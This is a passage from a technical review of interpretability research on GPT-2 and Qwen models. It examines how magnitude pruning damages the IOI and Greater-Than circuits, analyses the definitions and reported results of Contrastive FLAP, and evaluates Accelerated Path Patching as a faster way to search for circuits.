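Perplexity ranks the reversed model (74.6) ahead of the one that lost 30% of its heads at random (140.1). The mismatch with logit difference extends across the twelve pruned models, whose rankings on the two measures have a correlation of only 0.09, where 1 would mean full agreement.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) cites similar findings from other tasks. Perplexity can miss failures on questions that need factual knowledge, and accuracy can stay the same when some answers switch from right to wrong and as many switch from wrong to right.

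An accuracy of 17.7% on a choice between two names reveals a systematic error, so Faumi and Sumanathilaka's claim that accuracy also hides the reversal is too strong. Benchmarks that don't include the task would miss the error.

Checks on the model's structure can also miss the damage. All 26 heads are still present, and their attention is only slightly more spread out, covering the equivalent of 13.5 tokens on average instead of 11.4. Linear CKA, a measure of how closely two models' activations match, did better. At every sparsity, the model with neurons removed by magnitude had the worst logit difference and, on ordinary stories, the lowest similarity to the intact model. But as sparsity rose, its similarity kept falling while its preference for the wrong name grew weaker.

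### The Greater-Than task

The pair repeated the test on a second task with a known circuit. In Greater-Than, the model reads a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should continue it with a number above 32. Hanna, Liu and Variengien used path patching to find the components responsible (*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, 2023). They corrupted each prompt by changing the last two digits of the start year to 01, which makes almost any end year valid. They found that the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 do the comparison, while attention heads pass them the start year. When they gave the real prompt only to the circuit and the corrupted one to the rest of the model, GPT-2 small kept 89.5% of its performance.

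The intact model's top choice was a valid year 94.0% of the time. After pruning, Faumi and Sumanathilaka measured these accuracies:

| Removed | 30% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, by magnitude | 66.1% | 53.5% | 17.7% |
| Heads, at random | 49.9% | 1.0% | 8.2% |
| Neurons, by magnitude | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Neurons, at random | 33.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Losing neurons is again worse than losing heads in Greater-Than, because the MLPs do the comparison themselves. In IOI, the neurons instead supply information that the attention heads need to produce the answer. Pruning with the same score to the same sparsity can therefore leave one ability partly working and destroy another, depending on which kind of component performs it.

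Their results for individual heads on this task are less useful. They attribute a circuit of six heads (0.1, 1.5, 9.1, 10.7, 11.0 and 11.10) to Hanna and colleagues, whose published circuit includes only 0.1 and 9.1 of these. The accuracies above don't depend on that list.

### Where magnitude beats a random choice

By most measures, pruning attention heads by magnitude is clearly better than pruning them at random. At 30% sparsity, it gave an IOI logit difference of 0.200, compared with −0.706 for random selection, and it stayed ahead at 50% and 70%. At every sparsity, it also had higher Greater-Than accuracy than random selection and the lowest perplexity of the four methods. Heads with small query weights seem to matter less for text in general.

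However, the IOI result is weaker evidence than it looks. The model pruned by magnitude no longer had a working circuit, because its name movers had lost 91% of their contribution. It scored higher partly because fewer heads remained that pushed the output towards the wrong name. When neurons were pruned instead of heads, magnitude gave a worse IOI logit difference than random selection at all three sparsities.

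The comparison also mixes the effect of the score with the effect of how the cuts are divided among layers, because the magnitude versions rank components across the whole model while the random versions remove an equal share from each layer. The tests of Wanda and FLAP showed that changing this division can matter more than changing the score. A fairer baseline would remove the same number of components from each layer as magnitude pruning does, but choose them at random.

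### How far the results reach

The single random seed matters most for the models with randomly removed heads, because losing one or two early heads can disrupt the whole circuit.

Scoring heads by their query weights alone is an unusually narrow form of magnitude pruning. Query weights help determine where a head attends, but not what it writes. Their size is also an arbitrary measure of attention, because doubling a head's query weights and biases while halving its key weights and biases doubles the score without changing where the head attends. A norm over all of a head's weights might have removed a different set of heads.

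The pair also set the removed weights to zero without adding a bias term like FLAP's, so some of the damage may come from losing the constant part of what those weights contributed rather than from losing information about the names.

Results from one small model may not hold for larger ones. Gupta and colleagues studied IOI in six Pythia models with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters. In each model, they zeroed enough of the heads that retrieve the right name to remove 0.5 logits of direct contribution. The remaining components compensated fully in the smallest model, but in the largest the output still fell by about 0.38 logits. They also removed random halves of all heads. Larger models again compensated less when the removed half happened to include many of these retrieval heads, though more typical random cuts showed no clear trend with size. GPT-2 small has about 117 million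 parameters, so a larger model might compensate less for losing the same share of its name movers.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka compared magnitude only with random selection, not with any score that uses task data. Their results show that weight size is a poor guide to the IOI circuit, but not whether scoring components by comparing clean and corrupted prompts would have preserved the circuit.

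## Scoring heads by the difference between clean and corrupted activations

Contrastive FLAP, which Andersen and colleagues proposed in November 2025, gives each attention head a difference score, which measures how much the head's activations change between clean and corrupted prompts. This comparison separates channels that respond to a repeated name from channels that respond to any name, which can look the same on clean prompts alone.

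### From two sets of prompts to a ranking

The prompts in a pair must have the same number of tokens, because the method compares activations position by position. This sometimes requires slight rewording. In the gendered-pronoun task of Andersen and colleagues, the model should continue "So Emily is such a good friend, isn't" with "she". The corrupted prompt replaces "So Emily" with "That person", which doesn't indicate a gender. The first prompt includes "So" only to make the two the same length.

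The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on 200 clean prompts and their 200 corrupted partners.
2. In each attention block, record the channels that carry the heads' outputs.
3. Subtract the corrupted activations from the clean ones at every token position.
4. Take the norm of each channel's differences, multiply it by the size of the weights that read from the channel, and combine the results for each head.
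5. Rank all the heads in the model together and remove the lowest-scoring ones.

For the weight that connects channel $j$ to output $i$, the main text of the paper gives the score as

$$\tilde{S}_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \|X_j^{\text{clean}} - X_j^{\text{corr}}\|_2$$

This score is Wanda's, with the activation difference in place of the activation, although the method is named after FLAP. An appendix defines the score differently, as discussed below.

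The formula also fits a particular way of removing a head. Suppose we replace channel $j$'s clean value at token $t$ with its corrupted value. Output $i$ then changes by $W_{ij}(x_{tj}^{\text{corr}} - x_{tj}^{\text{clean}})$, and the squared changes add up to

$$\sum_t W_{ij}^2\,(x_{tj}^{\text{clean}} - x_{tj}^{\text{corr}})^2 = \tilde{S}_{ij}^2$$

The difference score estimates the local damage from patching in the corrupted activation, as Wanda's score does for zero ablation and FLAP's does for mean ablation. It needs only two runs per pair of prompts instead of a separate run for every head. However, it measures only the change in the output of the head's own layer, while patching measures the effect on the model's answer.

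To decide how many of the ranked heads to remove, Andersen and colleagues look for "cliff points", levels of sparsity at which performance suddenly drops because a head that the task depends on has been removed, and cut just before one. They consider the first drop above a sparsity of 0.6, the largest drop above 0.6, and a fixed sparsity of 0.75. The logit difference therefore helps determine the cutoff, though it isn't used to rank the heads. The minimum sparsity of 0.6 also means that about 86 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads are always removed, even if the task depends on some of them.

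### What the subtraction cancels

Some heads are active on every prompt, so scores based on size rate them highly whatever the task. If such a head has the same activations on the clean and corrupted prompts, subtracting one from the other leaves zero. The two prompts differ only in the information the task needs, so any difference in a head's activations must be a response to that information. A head with a large difference is therefore a good candidate for the circuit.

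Every step except the last follows from how the prompts are built. The last step rests on the empirical assumption that the heads that respond to the task information are also the ones the model uses to answer.

Andersen and colleagues call a head context-sensitive if it shows a distinct activation pattern only when a specific token pattern is present. Their example is an induction head, which their induction task illustrates. The clean prompt is "Today, Claire visited the library. There Cl". GPT-2 splits "Claire" into "Cl" and "aire", so the correct continuation is "aire". The corrupted prompt ends instead in "Tr", the start of "Tristan", a name that has not appeared.

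At the last token of the clean prompt, "Cl", an induction head attends to the "aire" that followed the earlier "Cl" and predicts "aire" again. The corrupted prompt ends in "Tr", which doesn't appear earlier, so the head has nothing to copy and its activations differ greatly between the two runs. A previous-token head attends from the last token to "There" in both prompts, so its activations barely differ.

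### Heads that the task needs but the score misses

The same example shows a weakness. An induction head can find "aire" only if a previous-token head has marked that token as the one that came after "Cl", so the model needs both heads.

In GPT-2, changing a token can't affect activations at earlier positions. The previous-token head marks "aire" long before the prompts diverge, so the difference in its output there is exactly zero. At the last token it reads "There" in both prompts, so the difference is zero there too. A head that attended only to the previous token would therefore score zero, even though removing it could disable the induction head.

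This is why Andersen and colleagues distinguish context-sensitive heads from task-critical heads, which a task needs. They say many task-critical heads are context-sensitive, but previous-token heads are an exception. To recover such heads, they add the heads that ordinary FLAP keeps.

In IOI, it is less clear whether the previous-token heads' clean and corrupted activations cancel. Andersen and colleagues argue that context-insensitive heads have nearly identical activations on both prompts and so get negligible scores. But they define these heads by their attention patterns, while the score depends on the heads' outputs.

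Suppose the corruption changes only the second "John" to "Alex". At the next word, "bought", a previous-token head attends to "John" in one prompt and "Alex" in the other, so its output changes and its score rises above zero. However, its known role in the circuit of Wang and colleagues is to copy the first "John" to the word "and". That word comes before the changed name, so the head's output there is the same in both prompts and adds nothing to the score. The score therefore comes from output that has no known role in the task.

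*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) describes a clearer case of steady attention with changing output. Six heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small have attention that is spread widely and depends only weakly on which tokens are present. Their combined output is close to a weighted sum over the surrounding text, so it changes with the words even though their attention hardly does.

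Gibson also uses the term "context-sensitive" differently, for neurons that respond to general properties of a text, such as one that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. That neuron would get a difference score near zero on a pair of IOI prompts, because changing "John" to "Alex" doesn't change the variety of English.

Conversely, a head can score highly without affecting the answer. Once a changed name enters the residual stream, any later head that reads from that position may change too. For example, a head that uses the name to help predict a verb could differ greatly between the prompts without affecting the choice between "Mary" and "John". Two heads could also change by equal and opposite amounts, so that both score highly even though their effects cancel.

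The norm also discards the sign of a change. A negative name mover, which lowers the logit difference, can score as highly as a name mover, which raises it. This helps a researcher who wants to find the whole mechanism, but the score can't distinguish the two kinds of head. Attribution scores, which multiply the difference by a gradient, are meant to solve this problem.

### How the choice of corruption changes the result

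*Attribution Patching* gives the usual advice that the clean and corrupted prompts should differ in one key detail. For IOI, we could reasonably change only the second "John" to "Alex", or replace all three names to get "When Tom and Anna went to the store, Alex bought a drink for". Both changes remove the repetition, but different heads can get a nonzero score under each.

| Head and position | One name replaced | All three names replaced |
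|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head at "and" | No change | Copies a different name |
| Duplicate token head at the third name | Finds no repeat | Finds no repeat |
| Name mover at "for" | Loses its reason to prefer "Mary" | Loses its reason to prefer either name, and the names are new |
| A head that keeps track of the latest name in any text, at "went" | No change | Records a different name |

Replacing one name can change activations at only the last five of the prompt's 14 tokens, while replacing all three can change them at 13. Scores from replacing all three names include the useful contribution of the previous-token heads, but they are also higher for every head that carries names for some other purpose. Replacing only one name removes more of that unrelated activity from the scores, but it also removes the previous-token heads' contribution.

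This affects how to read the IOI results of Andersen and colleagues, whose command for generating the data replaces all three names. If they used those prompts for the subtraction, the activations of the previous-token heads did not cancel. Replacing all three names might also explain why they selected heads with no known role in the task.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested how much two corruptions of the same prompt can differ in which heads they detect. One replaced the second "John" with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. The other kept the words but added random noise to the input embedding of the second "John". They then restored each head's clean output in the corrupted run, averaged the effects over 500 prompts, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean.

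When Zhang and Nanda measured the effect on the probability of the right name, swapping words detected three of the four S-inhibition heads, one of the three name movers and neither of the two duplicate token heads they looked for. Adding noise detected two S-inhibition heads, no name movers and one duplicate token head. They suspect that noise gives the model inputs unlike any it normally handles and disrupts its internal mechanisms, and they recommend swapping words instead. Their experiment measured patching effects rather than activation differences, but a difference score uses the same pairs of activations, so it also depends on how the input is corrupted.

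According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), the circuit that researchers find for the Greater-Than task can change substantially depending on whether the start year in the corrupted prompt ends in 01 or 00. A head's difference score therefore depends on the particular pair of prompts, and it may not hold for another way of corrupting the same task.

### Two definitions of the score

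The appendix of Andersen and colleagues describes a different calculation from the one in their main text. It computes an ordinary FLAP score for each head on the clean prompts, computes another on the corrupted prompts, and takes the absolute difference:

$$\tilde{S} = \left|\,S(X^{\text{clean}}) - S(X^{\text{corr}})\,\right|$$

The main text scores a head by the size of the difference between its clean and corrupted activations, while the appendix uses the difference between their sizes. These scores can differ, as a small example shows. The example has three heads with one channel each, all weights equal to 1, and the activation norm as the score. Each head has two activations per prompt, one at each of two token positions.

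| Head | Clean | Corrupted | Norm on clean prompt | Norm of the difference | Difference of the norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 4 | 3, 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3, 4 | 4, 3 | 5 | 1.41 | 0 |
| C | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Scoring heads on clean prompts alone would remove C first, although C is the only head that switches off when the task information disappears. Both versions of the difference score correct this and put A at the bottom. They score B differently because it is equally active on both prompts but at different positions. Its activations differ by −1 and 1, so the norm of the difference is $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, the highest of the three. B's norm is 5 on both prompts, so the appendix's method gives it zero, the same as A. Replacing the norm with the sample variance, which is closer to real FLAP, changes C's score under the appendix's method to 0.5 and leaves A and B at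 zero.

For any two sets of activations,

$$\big|\,\|x\| - \|y\|\,\big| \le \|x - y\|$$

When the score is a norm, the appendix's version therefore can't exceed the main text's. It can miss a change that the main text's version detects, but not the reverse.

Name movers could behave like head B. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the name movers kept the same attention pattern but with the two names' roles exchanged, so they copied "John" instead of "Mary". Subtracting activations would detect that change. But the altered sentence is also a normal IOI prompt, so over many random names the corrupted set has the same statistics as the clean one. Every head should then have about the same FLAP score on both sets, and the appendix's method would give the whole circuit scores near zero, apart from sampling noise.

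The reason is that the appendix's method does not use the pairing between clean and corrupted prompts. Shuffling the corrupted prompts, or drawing them with unrelated names, would not change the expected scores. The method detects a head that becomes more or less active overall, such as an induction head that has nothing to match, but misses a head that stays equally active while processing different content.

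Taking the difference of the scores has one advantage when the corruption replaces all three names. A head that merely carries names varies about as much with "Tom" and "Anna" as with "John" and "Mary", so the difference of the scores removes it, while the norm of the difference does not. Unfortunately, the difference of the scores also removes the previous-token heads. The claim that context-insensitive heads get negligible scores is therefore easier to defend for the appendix's definition than for the main text's formula.

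Standardising within each layer, as An and colleagues do in FLAP, can also erase the difference between clean and corrupted activations. If A, B and C made up a layer, their clean norms of 5, 5 and 1 would become 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41, and so would their corrupted norms of 5, 5 and 0. Subtracting after standardising would therefore give all three heads a score of zero, whereas subtracting first would preserve C's change.

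The paper alone does not settle which definition produced its results. The appendix presents its algorithm under the heading of implementation, which slightly favours the difference of scores, but the main text gives an explicit formula and says that the final scores come from the contrastive activations. The results therefore support comparing clean with corrupted prompts in general more than they support either formula. Anyone reproducing them should first check which calculation the released code performs.

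### One selection for the whole task

Contrastive FLAP ranks the heads once for a task and keeps the same ones for every prompt of that task. "Context-sensitive" describes how a head behaves, not a selection that changes with each prompt.

Some compression methods choose components while the model is running. In *Batch-wise Adaptive Pruning*, Kim, Takashiro and colleagues (2026) distinguish static pruning, which fixes the selection before the model starts to generate text, from adaptive pruning, which revises it during generation. A static selection can still depend on the input. Griffin, for instance, chooses neurons based on their activations on the user's prompt and keeps them for the whole answer. TEAL, an adaptive method, selects neurons again at each step. Kim and colleagues' method updates its selection every 20 tokens and keeps a record of which neurons were important earlier.

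These methods aim to speed up generation. They score neurons by the size of their activations on the current text, without a corrupted prompt for comparison. Kim and colleagues found that a fixed selection of neurons works poorly on long reasoning problems, because the important neurons change over thousands of generated tokens. That problem hardly arises in IOI, where the researcher measures a single next-token prediction.

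A fixed selection suits circuit research because a circuit is meant to explain a behaviour across all the prompts of a task. However, it puts heads that matter on only some prompts at a disadvantage. The norm is the square root of the squared differences summed over all prompts, so a head that changes on 10% of them gets $\sqrt{0.1}$, or about 32%, of the score of a head that changes by the same amount on all of them. If a task mixes several sentence forms that rely on different heads, ranking the heads separately for each form would reveal important heads that rank low on the combined score.

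## Which heads the difference score keeps, and how it speeds up circuit search

Contrastive FLAP works better for narrowing a circuit search than for finding the circuit itself. Andersen and colleagues concluded this after running it and ordinary FLAP on four models and five tasks and comparing the heads each one kept with the heads path patching found.

### Models, tasks and the performance test

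The four models are GPT-2 small (144 heads), GPT-2 large (720), Qwen2.5-0.5B (336) and Qwen2.5-7B (784). The tasks are IOI, Greater-Than, gendered pronouns, induction and Docstring. In Docstring, the model completes the documentation of a Python function with the arguments `first, page, names, size, files, read`. The documentation has already described `page` and `names`, so the next word should be `size`. The corrupted prompt changes the argument names so that `size` no longer appears. The logit difference is the logit for `size` minus the highest logit among the wrong argument names.

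To test a set of heads, the team ran the clean prompts, gave every head outside the set its corrupted activation, and measured performance, the percentage of the original logit difference that remained. Performance can exceed 100% if some heads outside the set lower the logit difference, as the negative name movers do in IOI.

This test suits a difference score. Excluding a head that behaves identically on both prompts does not change the output, because the head's corrupted activation equals its clean one. Setting the excluded heads to zero instead could therefore give quite different results.

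### Automatic path patching as the reference

To calculate recall, the team needed a reference circuit for every model and task, but only GPT-2 small has well-studied ones. They therefore automated path patching, working backwards from the output as Wang and colleagues did by hand. The procedure adds every head with a large effect to the circuit, then uses it as a receiver to search for more, and stops when it finds no new heads.

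Two thresholds determine which effects count as large. A head whose patching changes the logit difference by $x$ passes the first threshold if

$$|x| - |\bar{X}| > K' \cdot \text{SD}(X), \qquad K' = K + \frac{2}{\sqrt{l_s H}}$$

Here $\bar{X}$ and $\text{SD}(X)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the effects of all heads tested on that receiver, $l_s$ is the head's layer counted from one, and $H$ is the number of heads per layer. The rule adapts the two-standard-deviation cut-off used by Zhang and Nanda. Because it uses the absolute value, the rule can also keep heads that work against the right answer. The added term makes the test stricter in early layers, where effects are noisier. In GPT-2 small, it adds 0.58 to $K$ in the first layer and 0.17 in the last.

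A threshold measured in standard deviations is relative, so heads could pass it even if every effect were tiny. The search therefore applies a second threshold, a fixed value $\epsilon$, and adds no heads for a receiver unless at least one effect exceeds it.

The team tried four values of $K$ and four of $\epsilon$ on 100 prompts per task. From the 16 resulting circuits, they aimed to choose the smallest with a performance of at least 75%. For IOI on GPT-2 small, the circuits had these sizes and performances:

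| $K$ | $\epsilon$ = 0.02 | $\epsilon$ = 0.01 | $\epsilon$ = 0.002 or 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 heads, 94.2% | 34 heads, 112.9% | 115 heads, 113.5% |
| 1.5 | 19 heads, 52.5% | 31 heads, 110.3% | 112 heads, 112.0% |
| 2 | 18 heads, 41.2% | 25 heads, 104.6% | 46 heads, 110.8% |
| 2.5 | 13 heads, 27.4% | 21 heads, 97.0% | 27 heads, 106.4% |

Every recall figure depends on which circuit is used as the reference. The reference here has 21 heads, but the same search could have returned a circuit with anywhere from 13 to 115.

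The circuit's size can also jump after a small change in $\epsilon$, because $\epsilon$ determines whether the search continues past a receiver at all. For induction on GPT-2 small, the search found 8 heads with a performance of 49% whenever $\epsilon$ was 0.01 or more, regardless of $K$. Lowering $\epsilon$ to 0.002 gave at least 22 heads and a performance above 87%.

The team also didn't apply the 75% rule strictly. Their gendered-pronoun circuit for GPT-2 small has 5 heads and performs at 74.74%. The smallest circuit that passed 75% had 9 heads and reached 96.99%. Because the reference circuit has only 5 heads, finding or missing one changes recall by 20 percentage points.

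Path patching by hand gave circuits for GPT-2 small that were similar to the automatic ones but usually smaller. Over the five tasks, the manual circuits contained 67 heads, and the automatic ones contained 59 of those plus 33 others. For IOI, the manual circuit had 15 heads, and both it and the automatic circuit are smaller than the 26-head circuit of Wang and colleagues.

The results depend on how the prompt is corrupted as well as on the threshold. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted only the second "John", single-head patching missed most of the name movers. When they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead, they found all three with nearly every variant of their method. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that ACDC, an automated search that removes connections with small effects, is also sensitive to the choice of threshold and metric.

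### Heads kept at equal performance

The clearest evidence for contrastive FLAP comes from GPT-2 small. For each task, Andersen and colleagues looked for the smallest set of heads from each pruning method that performed as well as the reference circuit. Averaged over the five tasks, the results were:

| | Recall | Sparsity | Heads kept (of 144) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAP | 86.61% | 0.45 | about 79 |
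| Contrastive FLAP | 86.17% | 0.68 | about 46 |

The two methods kept almost the same share of the reference heads, but contrastive FLAP discarded many more of the others. If heads were chosen at random, the expected recall would equal the share of heads kept, which is 55% for FLAP and 32% for contrastive FLAP. FLAP's recall is about 1.6 times its random baseline, and contrastive FLAP's is about 2.7 times its own.

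On the gendered pronoun task, FLAP needed 87 heads to reach a performance of 72.98%, while contrastive FLAP reached 74.78% with 38 heads, including all 5 in the reference circuit. The other 33 were not in that circuit, so treating the pruned set as the circuit would mean explaining more than seven times as many heads as path patching found.

The reference circuits were smaller than the matched pruning sets in every task. The gap was at least 47.62% for FLAP and at least 4.17% for contrastive FLAP. The team attributes the gap to pruning methods scoring each head separately, which ignores how heads work together.

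The matched-performance averages can't be checked against the main table. The text presents these figures as results from that table, but the printed version contains a different experiment, in which each method stops at its own chosen sparsity. For gendered pronouns, for example, the table lists sets of 35 and 29 heads instead of 87 and 38.

An appendix describes a separate comparison that doesn't depend on matching performance. The team raised sparsity in steps of 0.01 and recorded when each method removed reference heads. On induction, FLAP removed its first reference head at a sparsity of 0.13, or about 19 of the 144 heads. Contrastive FLAP didn't remove one until 0.57, or about 82 heads.

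They also recorded the sparsity at which each method had lost half of the reference heads:

| Task | FLAP | Contrastive FLAP |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Greater-Than | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Gendered pronouns | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Induction | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Docstring | 0.74 | 0.79 |

Contrastive FLAP did better on every task except IOI, but usually by less than one would expect from when the first head was lost on induction. On Greater-Than, the two methods lost reference heads at nearly the same rate over most of the range.

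### Results at each method's chosen sparsity

For the main table, which covers all four models, the team cut each ranking either at a cliff point, just before performance drops suddenly, or at a fixed sparsity of 0.75. Each cell below gives performance, with the number of heads in brackets, first for FLAP and then for contrastive FLAP.

| Task | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 large | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
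|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 93.5% (49); 67.3% (22) | 70.0% (186); 51.4% (107) | 17.7% (19); 82.8% (113) | 9.4% (195); 71.2% (219) |
| Greater-Than | 7.6% (16); 69.4% (31) | 106.9% (186); 98.5% (150) | 34.5% (53); 87.0% (130) | 30.3% (195); 84.4% (132) |
| Gendered pronouns | 33.4% (35); 32.4% (29) | 68.2% (244); 98.2% (179) | 62.2% (70); 55.3% (59) | 2.0% (195); 21.3% (250) |
| Induction | 49.0% (9); 89.4% (45) | 41.6% (107); 96.8% (121) | 58.6% (83); 93.1% (127) | 77.5% (148); 61.6% (101) |
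| Docstring | 36.3% (23); 69.4% (52) | 75.3% (201); 45.2% (71) | 35.1% (19); 72.1% (133) | 36.5% (195); 70.6% (258) |

Over the 20 cases, FLAP averaged 47% performance at a mean sparsity of 0.79, and contrastive FLAP averaged 71% at 0.75. This gap may partly reflect how many heads each method kept. The numbers often differed greatly, and in 18 of the 20 cases the larger set performed better, whichever method produced it. For induction on GPT-2 small, FLAP kept only 9 heads, so it could have recalled at most 9 of the 22 in the reference circuit.

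The other two cases, gendered pronouns on GPT-2 large and Greater-Than on Qwen2.5-7B, favour contrastive FLAP without this complication, because it kept fewer heads than FLAP and performed much better. FLAP never performed much better than contrastive FLAP with fewer heads. Induction on GPT-2 large is nearly as clear, since contrastive FLAP kept 14 more heads than FLAP but reached 97% performance, compared with 42%.

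The IOI result on Qwen2.5-7B is harder to judge. Contrastive FLAP kept 219 heads and reached 71.23% performance, while FLAP kept 195 and reached 9.38%. FLAP may have passed a cliff point between 219 and 195 heads, where losing a few heads ruins performance. In four of the five tasks on this model, FLAP kept 195 heads, which corresponds to the fixed sparsity of 0.75, and its performance was between 2% and 36%. FLAP might have performed much better if it had stopped pruning earlier.

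On IOI in GPT-2 small, FLAP kept 49 heads, including 17 of the 21 in the reference circuit, while contrastive FLAP kept 22, including 16 of the 21. The contrastive set had only 6 heads outside that circuit, compared with FLAP's 32, and it included every type of head in the circuit. However, its performance was 67.34%, compared with 93.51% for FLAP. Either FLAP's one additional reference head was very important, the two sets missed different reference heads, or some of FLAP's 32 other heads contribute to the task.

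### When a set with lower recall performs better

On Docstring in GPT-2 small, contrastive FLAP kept 33 of the 46 reference heads, a recall of about 72%, along with 19 others. Its circuit's performance was 69.39%, higher than the reference circuit's 64.61%. If the task needed exactly the reference heads, missing 13 of them should have hurt performance. Andersen and colleagues conclude that recall alone is a poor measure of a circuit, and that the reference may be neither unique nor minimal.

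Similarly, on Greater-Than with Qwen2.5-7B, FLAP kept 18 of the 34 reference heads and reached 30% performance, while contrastive FLAP kept 16 and reached 84%. For gendered pronouns on GPT-2 large, both methods kept 49 of the 73 reference heads, yet their performance differed by 30 points. Performance depends on which reference heads a method misses and which other heads it keeps, and the percentage of reference heads kept doesn't show either.

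The printed recalls also contain errors. The recall of 36.33% for FLAP on Docstring in GPT-2 small must be wrong, because no whole number of heads out of 46 gives that percentage, and it repeats the performance figure next to it. The recall for the merged set for gendered pronouns on Qwen2.5-0.5B has the same problem. Small differences in recall therefore shouldn't carry much weight.

### Accelerated Path Patching

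Because the pruned sets were too large to serve as circuits, the team used pruning to shorten the search instead. Their method, Accelerated Path Patching, has four steps:

1. Select heads with FLAP on the clean prompts.
2. Select heads with contrastive FLAP on both sets of prompts.
3. Take the union of the two sets.
4. Run automatic path patching on the heads in the union only.

For the union, they tried every combination of the two methods' cut-offs and chose the best compromise between performance and size. The first three steps could also precede other search methods. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar two-stage approach for the connections between components.

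The union of the heads kept by FLAP and contrastive FLAP can perform much better than either set alone. For gendered pronouns on GPT-2 small, each set restored about a third of the logit difference, while their union of 48 heads restored 69% and included all 5 reference heads. On the same task with Qwen2.5-7B, the separate sets reached 2% and 21% performance, and the union reached 71%. But for induction on GPT-2 small, the union had only two more heads than the contrastive set and performed slightly worse.

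Recovering heads that behave the same on both prompts, which is Andersen and colleagues' reason for using the union, can't fully explain the gain in recall. If a head's activations are identical on both prompts, patching them from one prompt into the other has no effect, so path patching would not have put that head in the reference circuit. The reference heads that FLAP restores must therefore change between the prompts but still receive low contrastive scores. The definition in the paper's appendix would give low scores to some heads that change but stay equally active on both prompts.

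The mean reduction in heads over all 20 cases in the main table is about 65%, so the search usually starts with a little over a third of the heads. The abstract gives the average as 56%, but that is the smallest reduction in the table, for induction on Qwen2.5-0.5B.

### How much computation it saves

Path patching runs one sweep per receiver, so the compute it needs is roughly proportional to the number of receivers times the number of candidate heads. Keeping 35% of the heads should cut the compute per sweep by a factor of about 2.9. If the search then finds fewer heads, it also needs fewer sweeps. For IOI on GPT-2 large, the candidates fell from 720 to 220 and the final circuit from 193 heads to 92, which suggests the search needed about seven times less compute.

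The measured savings are consistent with this estimate. Accelerated Path Patching used 2.45 to 8.33 times fewer arithmetic operations than full path patching on GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-0.5B, and 4.11 to 14.87 times fewer on the two larger models. Computation time followed a similar pattern. Docstring always required the most computation, partly because its prompts are 52 tokens long, while those for IOI, the next longest, are 21.

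### How closely the faster search matches the full one

Across all models and tasks, the average performance of circuits was 70.42% with Accelerated Path Patching and 76.00% with full path patching. The 76.00% figure uses the reference circuits from the main pruning table, but four of those circuits are smaller in the table that compares the two searches. For example, the IOI circuit for Qwen2.5-7B has 121 heads instead of 221, and the Docstring circuit for GPT-2 small has 36 instead of 46. With the circuits in the comparison table, the average for full path patching is 74.6%, and the gap shrinks from 5.6 points to 4.2.

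Mean performance is not well suited to comparing the two searches, because both aim for the smallest circuit with a performance of at least 75%. A circuit that reaches 97% is not necessarily more successful than a smaller one that reaches 76%. Each search reached 75% in 11 of the 20 cases. The faster search found a smaller circuit in 11 cases, a larger one in 8 and one of the same size in the remaining case.

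Individual results vary widely:

| Model and task | Full path patching | Accelerated Path Patching | Heads in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 21 heads, 97.0% | 19 heads, 82.5% | 18 |
| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 8 heads, 79.7% | 18 heads, 76.7% | 7 |
| GPT-2 large, IOI | 193 heads, 92.6% | 92 heads, 68.3% | 92 |
| GPT-2 large, gendered pronouns | 73 heads, 73.9% | 23 heads, 79.7% | 23 |
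| Qwen2.5-0.5B, gendered pronouns | 25 heads, 86.8% | 33 heads, 60.8% | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Greater-Than | 34 heads, 79.3% | 62 heads, 79.4% | 23 |

For gendered pronouns on GPT-2 large, the faster search found a circuit that was less than a third the size of the reference, contained only reference heads, and performed better. The reference was therefore not minimal, so the low recall here is not a failure. For the same task on Qwen2.5-0.5B, the faster search found a circuit that was larger than the reference, performed worse, and shared only 11 heads with it.

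### Heads lost in the first stage

Path patching can't recover a head that pruning has already discarded, so the recall of the union limits the recall of the final circuit. Andersen and colleagues report that the union's mean recall was 82.39% on GPT-2 small, 80.07% on Qwen2.5-0.5B, 73.73% on Qwen2.5-7B and 68.12% on GPT-2 large, which averages to about 76%. The final circuits had a mean recall of about 64%, so most of the lost recall came from pruning.

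For IOI on GPT-2 large, the union contained only 103 of the 193 reference heads. The final circuit kept 92 of those and no others, and it performed 24 points below the reference. For Greater-Than on GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-7B, the second stage kept every reference head that survived pruning, so all the missing reference heads were lost in pruning.

Pruning one head can also cause the search to miss others, because it finds an early head only by its effect on a receiver already in the circuit. If pruning removed all four S-inhibition heads from the IOI candidates, the search would never use them as receivers. It could then miss the duplicate token and induction heads that feed them, even if those heads were still candidates.

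The first threshold may account for some of the further loss in the second stage, but only if the search calculates the mean and standard deviation from the remaining candidates alone. Suppose that, of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, three have an effect of 1.0 on a receiver, three have an effect of 0.4, and the rest have none. Ignoring the adjustment for early layers, with $K = 2$ a head needs an effect of at least 0.33 to qualify, so all six pass. If pruning then keeps those six and 48 of the others, the mean and standard deviation increase, which raises the cut-off to 0.56. The three weaker heads now fail, even though their effects have not changed. A lower $K$ would compensate, and the team tried all 16 combinations of thresholds again for the faster search.

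A researcher who needs a more complete circuit can also prune less in the first stage. Keeping half of the heads instead of 35% would require about 43% more computation per sweep, but still half as much as a sweep over the full model.

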